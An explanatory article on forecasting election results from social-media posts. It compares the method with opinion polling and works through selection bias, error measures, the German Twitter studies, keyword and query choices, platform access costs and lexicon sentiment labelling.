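# Predicting Elections from Social-Media Posts: Method, Accuracy, Privacy and Manipulation

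## What is being estimated, and how polls do it

Before an election, forecasters try to estimate each candidate's share of the vote. Opinion polls have supplied most of these estimates since the 1930s. Since about 2010, researchers, companies and campaigns have also tried to derive them from public social-media posts about parties and candidates. Much of this work uses tweets, the posts on Twitter, which was renamed X in 2023.

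Posts could supplement polls mainly by being faster and cheaper. People post at all hours, so an analyst can look at reactions to a debate the same evening, while a poll usually needs days of interviewing. Dimock (2026) writes in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* that rising costs have reduced the number of high-quality polls in the United States, and that some states and localities now have no reliable data. A cheap substitute would be most useful in those places. Posts also need no questionnaire, because people raise the subjects they care about in their own words. But nobody has asked them how they will vote, so the analyst has to infer it.

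The usual procedure runs as follows.

1. The analyst picks a platform, a period and a keyword filter (the list of names, hashtags and words that decides which posts to collect), then downloads the matching posts.
2. The analyst removes spam and, where possible, fake accounts.
3. A program labels each post by sentiment, meaning whether its wording is positive, negative or neutral, or by stance, meaning whether its author supports or opposes a given candidate.
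4. The analyst adds up the labels for each candidate, counting either posts or authors, and converts the totals into percentages, sometimes after reweighting the authors to resemble the electorate.

Those percentages then serve as estimates of vote share, the percentage of valid votes that a party or candidate receives.

### From a sample to a vote share

Like an analyst of posts, a pollster uses a few people to represent many. The target population is the people who will vote. No list of them exists before election day, so the pollster draws a random sample from something close to it, such as the voter register or a set of addresses, and tries to interview everyone drawn. Most people refuse or never reply. In January 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organisation, got answers from 92% of the people it sampled from its standing panel, but the response rate was 3% after counting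 everyone who had declined to join the panel or had since dropped out.

Many of those who do answer will stay at home on election day. People predict their own behaviour badly, as Dimock points out, and tend to report what they hope to do. Pollsters therefore build likely-voter models from stated intentions, records of past voting or both. Some firms keep or discard each respondent, while others assign a probability, so that a person with a 60% chance of voting counts as 0.6 of a voter. *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed US polls for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body. The review found smaller errors among the firms that used probabilities, though this comparison covers only firms that filled in the reviewers' questionnaire.

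Pollsters next weight the responses to match the electorate. Suppose graduates make up 50% of a poll's respondents but only 40% of voters, and candidate A has the support of 60% of graduates and 45% of everyone else. The raw average puts A on 52.5%. Weighting each group by its share of voters gives 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 45 = 51%. Statisticians call this post-stratification, and it works only to the extent that the graduates who answered resemble those who did not. American pollsters often also weight by party affiliation or by how respondents remember voting last time. *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026) cites a Pew count in which nearly 70% of national polls did so in 2024.

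Even a perfectly run poll would be off by a little, because chance decides who lands in the sample. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin of error at the customary 95% level is

margin of error = 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

With 1,000 respondents and a candidate on 50%, the fraction under the root is 0.25 / 1,000, or 0.00025. Its square root is 0.0158, and 1.96 times that is 0.031, so the poll puts the candidate at 50%, plus or minus 3.1 points. If the pollster repeated the poll many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true share. Halving the margin requires four times as many respondents.

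Polls estimate a candidate's lead less precisely than a candidate's vote share. In a two-way race, every point one candidate gains is a point the other loses, so the margin of error on the lead is twice the margin on either share, or about 6.2 points for the same 1,000 people. In late October 2026, Democrats led the polling averages by less than 4 points in six Republican-held US Senate seats. Morris and Marriner (2026) warned in *Democrats lead in 7 GOP-held Senate seats* that ordinary sampling error could reverse leads of that size.

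The formula also somewhat understates the margin of error in real polls. For the 8,512 people in Pew's January survey, it gives 1.1 points, but Pew reports 1.4, the margin expected from a simple random sample of about 4,900. Pew's margin is larger because the survey oversampled some groups and weighted respondents unequally.

### Why 2.4 million answers were not enough

Sampling error shrinks towards zero as samples grow. For 2.4 million respondents, the formula gives 0.06 of a percentage point. The *Literary Digest*, an American weekly magazine, received about that many responses to its 1936 presidential poll, but its estimate of the vote was wrong by nearly 20 points.

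The magazine had mailed about 10 million postcard ballots, mostly to people whose names came from telephone directories and car registrations, and it counted the returned cards without weighting them. The same method had predicted the winner in the four previous presidential elections. This time it gave 54% to the Republican, Alf Landon, and 41% to President Franklin Roosevelt, who won with 61%.

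The 1936 *Literary Digest* poll wrongly predicted a Landon win mainly because his supporters were more likely to reply than Roosevelt's. Textbooks have long blamed the mailing list, reasoning that people with telephones and cars during the Depression were richer and so more Republican. Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, checked this explanation against a May 1937 Gallup survey that had asked people how they voted, whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had returned it. After reweighting the data, Lusinchi estimated that Roosevelt had 56.6% of the two-party vote among everyone on the list, compared with 62.5% nationally. The list therefore accounts for 5.9 points of the error, and differences in who replied account for the other 13.7. Of every 100 people on the list, about 57 favoured Roosevelt and 43 favoured Landon. About 18%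 of the Roosevelt supporters and 31% of the Landon supporters returned their cards, giving roughly 10 replies for Roosevelt and 13 for Landon.

The exact split is uncertain because it rests on 764 people's memories several months after the event, and because Lusinchi had to assume a correction for those who had not replied. In 1988, the political scientist Peverill Squire used the same survey and attributed 11 points to the list and 7 to the replies. By both calculations, however, the magazine would have named the right winner if everyone had replied.

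This kind of error is called selection bias. It occurs when the people observed differ from the voters they are meant to represent, and a larger sample does not remove it. The textbook Bit by Bit, in *Representation*, explains the *Digest*'s mistake in terms of variance and bias: more respondents reduce the random scatter of an estimate but do not necessarily bring its centre closer to the truth.

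Posts resemble the returned *Digest* cards much more than they resemble a random sample. The people who write them chose to join a platform and to post about politics, some of them hundreds of times. *Don't Turn Social Media Into Another 'Literary Digest' Poll* (Gayo-Avello, 2011) drew the parallel using 250,000 tweets by 20,000 users about the 2008 US presidential race. A website had invited Twitter users to declare their votes under a shared hashtag, and among the declared voters from Florida in that collection, 81% had chosen Barack Obama. He won 51% of the state's vote, and collecting more tweets from the same sort of people would not have narrowed the gap.

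### Winner, vote share or movement

Studies often use "predict" to mean naming the winner, estimating each candidate's vote share, or tracking opinion over time. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Whether a poll names the winner is a crude test of its accuracy. An estimate of 51–49 in a race that ends 49–51 picks the loser but is only 2 points off each candidate's share, while an estimate of 55–45 in a race that ends 70–30 picks the winner but is 15 points off. *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) found both kinds of miss. The final polling average had the wrong leader for governor of Texas, and had the right one in Georgia but badly understated the margin. A long record of correct calls may also mean little if most of the races were safe. After 2020, AAPOR warned that most pre-election polls lack the precision to call even "semi-close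 contests", according to Good Morning America's *2024 polls were accurate but still underestimated Trump*.

The standard measure of accuracy for vote shares is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the gap between estimated and actual shares. If an estimate gives three parties 40, 35 and 25% and they receive 44, 33 and 23%, the gaps are 4, 2 and 2 points and the MAE is 2.7 points.

Comparing such figures can mislead in two ways. First, American reviews usually measure the error on the margin between the top two candidates. In a two-way race, this is twice the error on each candidate's share, so a "3-point miss" in a poll review corresponds to an MAE of 1.5. Second, including tiny parties lowers the average error, because predictions for a party with 1% of the vote are rarely off by much. A study that includes ten such parties will therefore report a lower MAE than one that covers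 only the main contenders, even if its predictions for those contenders are no better.

Movement in support is in one way easier to estimate than its level. A series built from posts could overstate one candidate's support by 20 points every day and still rise and fall at the right moments, because a constant bias cancels when the analyst subtracts one day's figure from another's. But the bias may change. A good debate may make one side's supporters more eager to post without changing any votes. The choice of target also explains some apparent conflicts in the literature. Gayo-Avello notes that an early study of the 2009 German election, which reported success, compared tweets with the result, while a more sceptical American study compared them with polls.

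Whatever the target, a method's error should be compared with that of a baseline, a simple prediction the method must beat to show that it adds information. The obvious baseline is the last election's result, which is often hard to beat because most people vote as they did before. Pasek and colleagues remark that a pollster who knew exactly who would turn out in 2024, and how those people had voted in 2020, could have predicted the outcome almost perfectly. Without that knowledge, the baseline does worse. Joe Biden won the national vote by 4.5 points in 2020 and Donald Trump won it by 1.5 in 2024, so repeating the old margin would have missed by 6 points, compared with 2.6 for the national polls.

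A forecast also differs from an estimate of current opinion. Polls show approximately where a race stands on the days of the interviews, and AAPOR cautioned in its 2024 guidance that they "are not predictive". A forecaster has to allow for late changes of mind and for errors that all the polls share, and normally states the result as a probability. On the eve of the 2026 midterms, FiftyPlusOne gave Democrats a 98% chance of winning the House of Representatives and a 79% chance of winning the Senate, while *The Economist* gave them an even chance in the Senate, according to *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026). Democrats won both chambers, but that does not by itself prove that 79% was a better forecast than 50%. Judging which forecaster is more accurate requires many races and forecasts published before the vote. Much of the work on social-media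 posts does not meet the second condition. Gayo-Avello, for example, began collecting data only after the 2008 election.

### How far recent polls have missed

Pasek and colleagues compared 611 poll results from the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign with the certified counts. The average absolute error on the margin was 3.3 points, down from 5.3 in 2020 and 5.2 in 2016. The 2024 error was 2.3 points for the presidency in swing states, 5.0 for governors and 7.0 for individual House seats. Their figures for presidential polls go back further. A plus in the signed columns means the polls overstated the Democrat.

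| Year | National polls, absolute error | National polls, signed error | State polls, absolute error | State polls, signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3.9 | −3.3 | 4.7 | −1.7 |
| 2004 | 2.3 | +1.4 | 3.3 | +1.1 |
| 2008 | 2.2 | −0.1 | 3.5 | +0.2 |
| 2012 | 3.1 | −3.0 | 3.2 | −1.9 |
| 2016 | 2.1 | +1.0 | 5.7 | +3.3 |
| 2020 | 4.1 | +3.7 | 4.8 | +4.0 |
| 2024 | 2.6 | +2.5 | 3.0 | +2.6 |

In 2024 the signed error of the national polls was almost as large as the absolute error, so nearly all of them overestimated the Democrat's margin, and averaging them could not have cancelled the error. Still, an error of 2.6 points on the margin is about 1.3 points on each candidate's share. An estimate from posts has to come close to that accuracy to replace a national poll.

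Polls did worse in the November 2026 midterms than in 2024, and they erred in the opposite direction. With counting nearly complete, Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, concluded for Pew that the polls had the direction of the election right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. *Early 2026 election analysis finds polls understated Democratic margins* (2026) reports that, in the first version of that analysis, Democrats beat their polling averages by at least 2 points in 23 of 27 Senate and governor races, and by about 4 points on average. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, found a miss of 3.5 points across a wider set of races, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 since 1998. In the national House vote, the polls had Democrats ahead by about 9 points, and the party was on course to win by about 14. These are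 errors of polling averages, which contain less random noise than individual polls, so they are not exactly comparable with the 2024 figure for individual polls.

Accuracy also varied between pollsters. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, calculated pollsters' average errors on the margin in six close Senate races. The errors ranged from 2.1 points for the *New York Times*/Siena poll to 7.15 for Emerson, although Emerson had polled only four of the six races.

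The cause is still in dispute. Morris, who runs a poll himself, blames the likely-voter models. In his autumn polls, respondents who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the result, but his final published estimate was 12. His final poll also captured the Trump voters who had switched sides. Among Trump voters who said they would definitely vote, 9% backed Democrats for the House, compared with 7% in a separate survey of actual voters. In *Total Recall Bias*, Nuttycombe, Foley and Kersting point to weighting by how respondents remember voting. Some people who voted for Trump in 2024 no longer say so. When a pollster scales the remaining, more loyal Trump voters up to the group's full 2024 size, the sample becomes too Republican. The researchers estimate that this is enough to understate Democrats by 1 or 2 points. Both explanations may be partly right.

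Posts may not have helped with either problem. An analyst can rarely tell from a post whether its author will vote, and must guess how authors voted in the past before weighting them by it.

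## Collecting the posts: keywords, dates and platform access

An analyst collecting posts has to choose a platform, a keyword filter, a period, and a language or country. Each choice can move the estimate by several points before anyone labels the posts. The 2009 German federal election illustrates this well because two teams separately collected tweets about it and published their counts.

Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2010), in *Predicting Elections with Twitter*, made the first published attempt to estimate a national election result from tweets, according to *140 Characters to Victory?* (2015). They collected 104,003 tweets posted between 13 August and 19 September 2009, before Germany's election on 27 September, that named one of six parties or a prominent politician from one of them. They estimated vote shares by counting how often each party's name came up, and used a sentiment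 tool only for other purposes. The conservative CDU had 30.1% of the mentions, so its estimated vote share was 30.1%.

In *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2012) repeated the count with tweets they had collected during the same campaign. The table compares the two counts, which cover the same parties and dates, with the election result. Vote shares are percentages of the votes cast for these six parties, not of all votes.

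| Party | Votes (%) | Mentions, Tumasjan (%) | Mentions, Jungherr (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU (conservatives) | 29.0 | 30.1 | 28.6 |
| CSU (the CDU's Bavarian sister party) | 6.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| SPD (social democrats) | 24.5 | 26.6 | 22.6 |
| FDP (liberals) | 15.5 | 17.3 | 17.2 |
| Die Linke (socialists) | 12.7 | 12.4 | 12.7 |
| Greens | 11.4 | 8.0 | 14.2 |
| **MAE (points)** | | 1.65 | 1.51 |

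Both errors are small. *Election Forecasts With Twitter* (Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues, 2011) reports MAEs of 1.1 to 1.7 points for the last polls from six German institutes. But the two collections of tweets differed more than their average errors suggest. Jungherr and colleagues found 178,825 party mentions, while the first team found only 102,666. The reason is unknown because the 2010 paper does not explain how the team downloaded its tweets. The Greens' share was more than 3 points too low in one collection and almost 3 points too high in the other. The MAE does not show this 6-point difference because it ignores the direction of errors.

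### Platform, language and place

Most researchers have used Twitter, largely because its posts were public, searchable by keyword and, until 2023, often free to download. Whatever keywords they choose, they can only collect posts from people who use the platform. Tumasjan and colleagues report that Twitter had 1.8 million German users in June 2009, 71% of whom had visited only once. They also cite a November 2009 survey of 1,707 German users, in which 64% were men, 67% had a degree and the typical age was 31.

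The analyst wants posts from platform users who can vote in the election. Twitter profiles have only a free-text field for location, which users can leave empty or fill with a joke, so researchers often rely on language instead. Gayo-Avello (2012), in *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data*, accepts this for German and Dutch elections. Someone who tweets in German about German parties probably lives in Germany, although a few will be Austrian or Swiss. The assumption fails for elections in English-speaking countries, since people in much of the world comment on American politics in English. Yet only two of the studies Gayo-Avello reviewed restricted their data by location.

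Filtering by language can remove most of a collection. For their study of the 2013 German election, *Digital Trace Data in the Study of Public Opinion* (2017), Jungherr, Schoen and colleagues bought 6,677,795 keyword-matched tweets from Gnip, a data vendor. They kept only tweets from accounts with Twitter's menus set to German, which left 1,390,571, or 21%. Twitter also offered automatic language detection for each tweet, but they avoided it because outsiders could not check how it worked. They acknowledge that their filter excludes Germans who use Twitter with English menus. It is hard to know whether those people vote differently from other German users.

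### False matches, missed posts and stale keywords

A keyword filter makes two kinds of mistake, collecting posts that have nothing to do with the election and missing posts that do.

A keyword can match irrelevant posts. For *Political Elections Under (Social) Fire?*, Kellner, Rangosch and colleagues (2019) searched for the abbreviations of the main German parties during 2017 and collected 9.5 million tweets. In a sample, they found surprisingly many in Portuguese, in which "fdp" abbreviates a common swearword. Twitter had mislabelled the language of these tweets, so a language filter could not remove them. The team dropped every tweet containing the term, 7.56% of the total. That was acceptable in a study of propaganda, but a forecaster could not leave out the FDP, which went on to win 10.7% of the vote. Requiring a second German political word in each FDP tweet would remove the Portuguese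 ones, but also some genuine mentions. The FDP would then look weaker unless the analyst imposed the same condition on every party.

Keywords that are also ordinary words cause the same problem, but it is harder to notice. "Linke" is both a party's name and the German word for "left", and "Piraten" can mean the Pirate Party or pirates.

Keyword filters can miss posts in which people misspell names, drop accents or use nicknames. Jungherr and colleagues grouped variants such as "grüne", "gruene", "bündnis" and "buendnis" so that each counted as a mention of the Greens. The keyword list in *Social Media Monitoring of the Campaigns for the 2013 German Bundestag Elections* (2013) includes "Schwampel", slang for a coalition of conservatives, liberals and Greens. Replies are harder to catch because someone who answers a post about the CDU doesn't need to name the party again. Tumasjan and colleagues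 mention an earlier study of political discussion boards in which only 60% of messages named a party. They expected to miss a smaller share of tweets because Twitter users add searchable hashtags.

Counting only hashtags introduces a bias, because some parties' supporters use them far more than other parties' supporters do. In the 2013 data, the Pirate Party had 14% of party mentions when Jungherr and colleagues counted any keyword and 29% when they counted only hashtags. The party won 2.2% of the vote. Across eight parties, the mean absolute error was 7.36 percentage points with keywords and 9.68 with hashtags. Predicting that each party would repeat its previous result would have given an error of 3.58 points.

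Keyword lists also become outdated, because campaigns invent new words. In 2017 the right-wing AfD campaigned under the hashtag #traudichdeutschland ("dare to, Germany"), which became the sixth most common hashtag in the collection that Kellner and colleagues made. They were searching only for party abbreviations, so they caught the slogan only when a tweet also contained something like "afd". If an analyst tracking support over time adds such a slogan halfway through, the party behind it suddenly gains mentions, and the analyst may mistake the increase for a surge in support. It is safer to rerun the longer list over the whole period. Where the platform does not sell old posts, the analyst can keep the original list for the main series and run the longer one alongside it.

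False matches and missed posts would do little harm if they affected every party equally. They rarely do, so the analyst has to measure them party by party, by reading a random sample of matches and a sample of political posts that the filter did not use. A corrected count is then

corrected count = matches × (share of matches that are relevant) ÷ (share of relevant posts that the filter catches)

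Suppose a keyword filter returns 10,000 posts for party A, of which 90% are relevant, and 5,000 for party B, of which 60% are relevant. If the filter catches 75% of the relevant posts about each party, the corrected counts are 12,000 and 4,000. Party A's share of the two-party total is then 75%, compared with 67% from the raw counts. The published studies of the 2009 election contain no such correction.

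### One joint query or one for each candidate

Analysts can seldom download every matching post, so the way they set up the search can greatly change each candidate's share of the sample. Suppose 9,000 posts today mention candidate A, 1,000 mention candidate B, and the analyst can collect only 1,000. A single query for posts naming either candidate should return about 900 for A and 100 for B. Two separate queries, each limited to 500 posts, will return 500 for each candidate. Splitting the search raises B's share of the sample from about 10% to 50%.

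*PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) used a joint query for this reason when polling X users about the 2024 US presidential election with a large language model. Cerina argues that separate queries oversample each candidate's supporters and so overstate support for small parties. This applies only when a limit cuts off the results, since two unlimited queries would return all 9,000 posts about A and all 1,000 about B. Cerina grants that separate queries are useful for collecting enough posts about a minor party to study it properly. The analyst then has to correct the distortion by weighting the posts, so that in the example each collected post about A counts as 18 and each one about B counts as 2.

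Even a well-designed joint query finds only people who write about the candidates, and these people follow politics more closely than most voters. Cerina therefore used half of the download allowance for topics picked at random from the day's trending list, hoping to reach people who were posting about something else. Cerina calls the even split arbitrary, and it would need adjusting in other countries.

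### Adding one party

Tumasjan and colleagues counted six parties. Jungherr and colleagues added a seventh, the Pirate Party, which campaigned on internet freedom and had many supporters online. With the same dates and the same method, the calculation becomes:

| Party | Votes (%) | Mentions (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU | 28.4 | 18.6 | 9.8 |
| CSU | 6.8 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| SPD | 24.0 | 14.7 | 9.3 |
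| FDP | 15.2 | 11.2 | 4.0 |
| Die Linke | 12.4 | 8.3 | 4.1 |
| Greens | 11.1 | 9.3 | 1.8 |
| Pirate Party | 2.1 | 34.8 | 32.7 |
| **Total** | | | **65.5** |

Dividing 65.5 by seven gives an MAE of 9.4 points, up from 1.51 without the Pirates. The method would have made the Pirates the largest party in Germany. It overestimates their share by 33 points, which is half of the total error. The other half arises because shares must add up to 100, so the other parties' combined share is 33 points too low.

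Some of those mentions may have been about real pirates, and Jungherr and colleagues do not report checking for this. Removing false matches would not have made the method accurate, however, because about 96% of the matches would have to be false to bring the Pirate Party's share of mentions down to its share of the vote.

A simple baseline is more accurate for a party like this. The Pirates did not exist at the previous federal election in 2005, so an analyst who repeated that result would have predicted 0% for them and been wrong by about 2 percentage points.

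### Changing only the dates

Jungherr and colleagues then went back to the original six parties and varied the collection period.

| Tweets from (2009) | Days | Error for the Greens | MAE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 August to 27 September | 46 | 3.31 | 2.13 |
| 13 August to 19 September | 38 | 2.81 | 1.51 |
| 20 August to 19 September | 31 | 2.81 | 1.62 |
| 27 August to 19 September | 24 | 2.93 | 1.82 |
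| 3 to 19 September | 17 | 2.47 | 1.90 |
| 10 to 19 September | 10 | 3.38 | 2.17 |
| 17 to 19 September | 3 | 6.51 | 3.34 |

The period Tumasjan and colleagues chose gives the lowest error of the seven. It starts on an ordinary Thursday and stops eight days before the vote. Continuing to election day, the more obvious choice, raises the MAE to 2.13, worse than any of the six institutes' polls. A reader cannot rule out luck, because the team never explained the dates and published the paper after the election, though nothing suggests that they tried several periods and reported the best.

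Other researchers' collection periods also vary. The studies in Gayo-Avello's meta-analysis began collecting posts anywhere from one week to three years before the vote, although all except the one by Tumasjan and colleagues continued until the election. A long period includes opinions that people have since abandoned, while a short one makes the estimate too sensitive to that week's events.

A party's daily mentions vary much more than its support. In the 2013 data, the FDP had 434 keyword mentions on a median day and 18,465 on its busiest. Almost a quarter of its mentions in twelve weeks fell on that one day, so its share of mentions depends considerably on whether that day is included. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that the party drew attention that September partly because it had just done badly in the Bavarian state election.

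### The reply, and what survives of each side

The original team replied in *Where There is a Sea There are Pirates* (Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues, 2012) that their data and analyses supported their conclusions well. According to Gayo-Avello (2012), in *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter*, they argued that tweets should complement polls, not replace them, and that prediction had not been their main finding. Gayo-Avello was unconvinced, regarded both points as a retreat, and noted that the original paper's title included the phrase "predicting elections with Twitter".

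This criticism seems slightly unfair on the first point, since the 2010 paper had already suggested that Twitter "may complement traditional methods of political forecasting". But it also called Twitter a valid real-time indicator of political sentiment, and Jungherr and colleagues were disputing that broader claim.

The 2010 paper's omission of the Pirate Party is easier to defend than its critics allowed. Jungherr and colleagues objected that the paper gave no rule for choosing parties, and that if polls had guided the choice, the method was not independent of polls. But the paper describes its six parties as those represented in parliament, and all six held seats both before and after the election. An analyst could therefore have fixed the list in advance without consulting polls.

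Limiting the estimate to parties already in parliament has a serious drawback, because it leaves out new ones. It would have missed the most important change in Germany's 2017 election, when the AfD first entered the federal parliament with 12.6% of the vote.

The rule also failed in 2013. Applied to the counts that Jungherr and colleagues published for that year, for the six parties then in parliament and without the Pirates or the AfD, it gives an MAE of 7.7 points. The FDP had 22% of the mentions and 5% of the votes, while the CDU had 21% of the mentions and 38% of the votes. The dates and keywords differed from those of 2009, so this is not an exact repetition, but the gap is too large for small differences in procedure to explain.

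A second team confirmed the 2009 result with its own data, finding an even lower error for the same parties and dates. Both counts were more accurate than assuming the previous election's result would repeat, which by Gayo-Avello's calculation would have missed by 3.75 points on average. But the 2009 result did not establish that counting mentions is a reliable way to predict elections. Jungherr and colleagues showed that the result depended on choices nobody had justified, and their 2013 data suggest that mentions mostly measure attention, which matched support in 2009 but not in 2013.

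### Who can still obtain posts

Both German teams worked when tweets cost researchers little or nothing. In 2017 Kellner and colleagues could still use a free public stream, which delivered matching tweets up to a limit of 1% of all tweets, and they seldom reached that limit. From 2021 Twitter's academic programme also let approved researchers search the full archive and download up to 10 million tweets a month.

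In 2023, after Elon Musk had bought Twitter, the company restricted its API, the interface programs use to download posts, and then sold subscriptions that could cost thousands of dollars, as Onizuka (2026) recounts in *Vous voulez publier automatiquement un lien sur X ?*. For the 2024 US election, Cerina paid $100 for every 10,000 tweets and could search only the previous seven days. X later settled on flat plans at $200 and $5,000, then replaced them with pay-per-use pricing in April 2026, according to Duong (2026) in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*.

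Each post that X returns now costs half a cent, so $100 buys 20,000 posts (Akdogan, 2026, *X API Pay Per Use*). Cerina paid twice as much per post. X caps these pay-per-use plans at 3 million posts a month, and customers who want more need an Enterprise contract.

At that rate, as many tweets as Tumasjan and colleagues collected would cost about $520, which most research groups could afford. The 6.7 million that Jungherr and colleagues began with for 2013 would cost about $33,000 and take three months of allowance. About $26,000 of that would be spent on tweets that their language filter then removed. An analyst can avoid that expense by adding a language condition to the query, but must then rely on automatic language detection, which Jungherr and colleagues had avoided and which failed on the Portuguese swearword. Prices therefore push analysts towards narrower keywords, shorter periods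 and capped samples.

Researchers who study Europe can also request data under the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 40(12) obliges platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to give qualifying researchers access to publicly visible data. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and use the data only to study "systemic risks" in the EU. Those risks include harm to electoral processes, so a study of fake accounts in a campaign fits easily, though one that only forecasts vote shares fits less well. A company that sells forecasts does not qualify. Article 40(4) gives researchers vetted by a national regulator access to non-public data, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025.

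In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to access public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Conditions on other platforms vary widely:

- TikTok has a research interface for academic and non-profit researchers in certain countries, who must apply. Its posts are videos, so a keyword search depends heavily on captions and hashtags.
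- Reddit began charging for large-scale access in 2023 and cut off Pushshift, the archive behind much of the academic work on the site.
- Facebook's owner, Meta, closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in August 2024. Approved researchers can search public posts in its replacement, the Meta Content Library, but mostly have to analyse them inside a controlled environment.
- Bluesky lets anyone read its whole public stream free of charge and without applying. It is much smaller than X, however, and many of its users joined because they disliked the direction X had taken under Musk, so its political mix is far from the electorate's.

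The platform that is easiest to collect posts from represents voters poorly, and the platform researchers have studied longest charges for each post collected.

These restrictions make estimates harder to check. Jungherr and colleagues could test the 2009 claim because they happened to have collected their own tweets during the campaign. A sceptic today would have to pay to collect the tweets again, and some would be missing because users delete posts and platforms suspend accounts. Twitter's rules have long limited how researchers may pass on the text of tweets, so many share only ID numbers, and other teams must download each tweet again. Under a seven-day search limit like Cerina's, anyone repeating the search had to do so within the week.

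Analysts can still make their estimates checkable with little effort by publishing the exact query, party list and dates before the vote, and the daily number of matching posts for each party afterwards. These totals don't include anyone's posts, but they would let readers add or drop a party, or move the start date, and see how much the estimate changes.

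## Labelling the posts: sentiment, stance and classifier error

After collecting the posts, the analyst has to work out which party or candidate, if any, each author supports. Reading 100,000 posts would take months, so a program labels most of them. It may count words from a fixed list, learn from posts that people have labelled, or follow written instructions. All of these methods mislabel some posts, and the mistakes rarely cancel out.

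### One sarcastic post, several labels

*Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse with LLMs* (Sucu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a post that is hard to label: "Great, another tax cut for the rich—just what we needed!" Suppose party A passed the tax cut and party B voted against it.

| What the analyst asks | Label |
|---|---|
| Sentiment, judged by counting positive and negative words | Positive |
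| Sentiment, judged by a reader who notices the sarcasm | Negative |
| Stance on the tax cut | Against |
| Stance on party A | Probably against |
| Stance on party B | Possibly in favour, but the post gives little evidence |

A forecaster needs to know each post's stance toward the parties. Detecting sarcasm helps, but sentiment and stance can also differ in sincere posts. *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tweet that calls discharging sewage into the sea terrible. The tweet's sentiment is negative, and its writer opposes sewage discharge but favours environmental protection. Similarly, a candidate's supporters often write angrily about how the press treats their candidate. An analyst who equates negative wording with opposition will count these supporters as opponents.

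### Counting words from a list

The lexicon method needs no hand-labelled posts. The analyst first removes links and usernames and splits each post into words. Many analysts also drop common words such as "the" and reduce the rest to their stems, so that "warmer" and "warmest" both become "warm". *On the frontiers of Twitter data and sentiment analysis in election prediction* (Alvi et al., 2023), a review of 80 papers, describes these steps. The program then looks up each word in the list, adding 1 for a positive word and subtracting 1 for a negative one. The post is positive if the total is above zero, negative if it is below zero, and neutral if it is zero. The tax-cut post scores +1 for "great".

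Labelling posts with a word list is fast, and anyone with the same list can reproduce the labels. But their accuracy depends on how well the list matches the way people write about politics.

### The 2010 US Senate races

In *Limits of Electoral Predictions Using Twitter*, Gayo-Avello, Metaxas and Mustafaraj (2011) tried mention counting and a lexicon on six contested Senate races. For the January 2010 special election in Massachusetts, they collected 234,697 tweets by 56,165 users. For the other five races, held that November, they searched a sample of tweets from the last week of the campaign and found 13,019 by 6,970 users.

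They left out tweets that named both opponents. Each candidate's share of the remaining tweets was the volume estimate. For the sentiment estimate, they labelled the tweets with a published word list, dropped the neutral ones and counted criticism of one candidate as support for the other:

A's share = (positive tweets about A + negative tweets about B) ÷ (all positive and negative tweets about either)

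With 300 positive and 200 negative tweets about A, and 100 positive and 400 negative tweets about B, A would get (300 + 400) / 1,000, or 70%.

The table gives the Democrat's percentage of the two-party vote. Bold marks estimates that had the right winner.

| State | Democrat v. Republican | Result | Volume | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Coakley v. Brown | 47.6 | 53.9 | **46.5** |
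| Colorado | Bennet v. Buck | 50.9 | 26.3 | **63.3** |
| Nevada | Reid v. Angle | 53.1 | **51.2** | 48.4 |
| California | Boxer v. Fiorina | 54.1 | **57.9** | 47.8 |
| Kentucky | Conway v. Paul | 44.3 | **4.7** | **43.1** |
| Delaware | Coons v. O'Donnell | 58.6 | 32.1 | 38.8 |
| **MAE (points)** | | | 17.1 | 7.6 |

Each method correctly predicted three of the six winners, as many as one would expect from tossing a coin. Predicting a win for the incumbent would have been right in all three states where a sitting senator was running. Predicting 50% for every candidate would have produced an MAE of 4.1 points, lower than that of either method.

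An analyst could also easily have reported a success from the Massachusetts tweets by pooling those sent before and after the vote. Coakley had 53.9% of the mentions in the six days before the vote and 29.7% in the ten hours after it, when people were writing about Brown's victory. Her pooled share was 46.7%, less than a point from the result, but only because some of the tweets were by people who already knew it.

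Sentiment had less than half the error of volume, but Chung and Mustafaraj (2011), in *Can Collective Sentiment Expressed on Twitter Predict Political Elections?*, doubted that this meant the lexicon was picking up opinion, so they checked the labels. They took Massachusetts users who had tweeted only once in the collection, so that no prolific author could dominate, and labelled their tweets by hand as supporting or opposing Brown or Coakley, or as neutral. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

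| Label given by hand | Lexicon: positive | Lexicon: negative | Lexicon: neutral | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports a candidate | 461 | 114 | 432 | 45.8% |
| Opposes a candidate | 180 | 191 | 209 | 32.9% |
| Neutral | 254 | 110 | 266 | 42.2% |

Overall, the lexicon labelled 41.4% of the tweets correctly. Picking one of the three labels at random would be right a third of the time, and calling every tweet positive would have been right 45.4% of the time. Among tweets that opposed a candidate, the lexicon labelled almost as many positive as negative.

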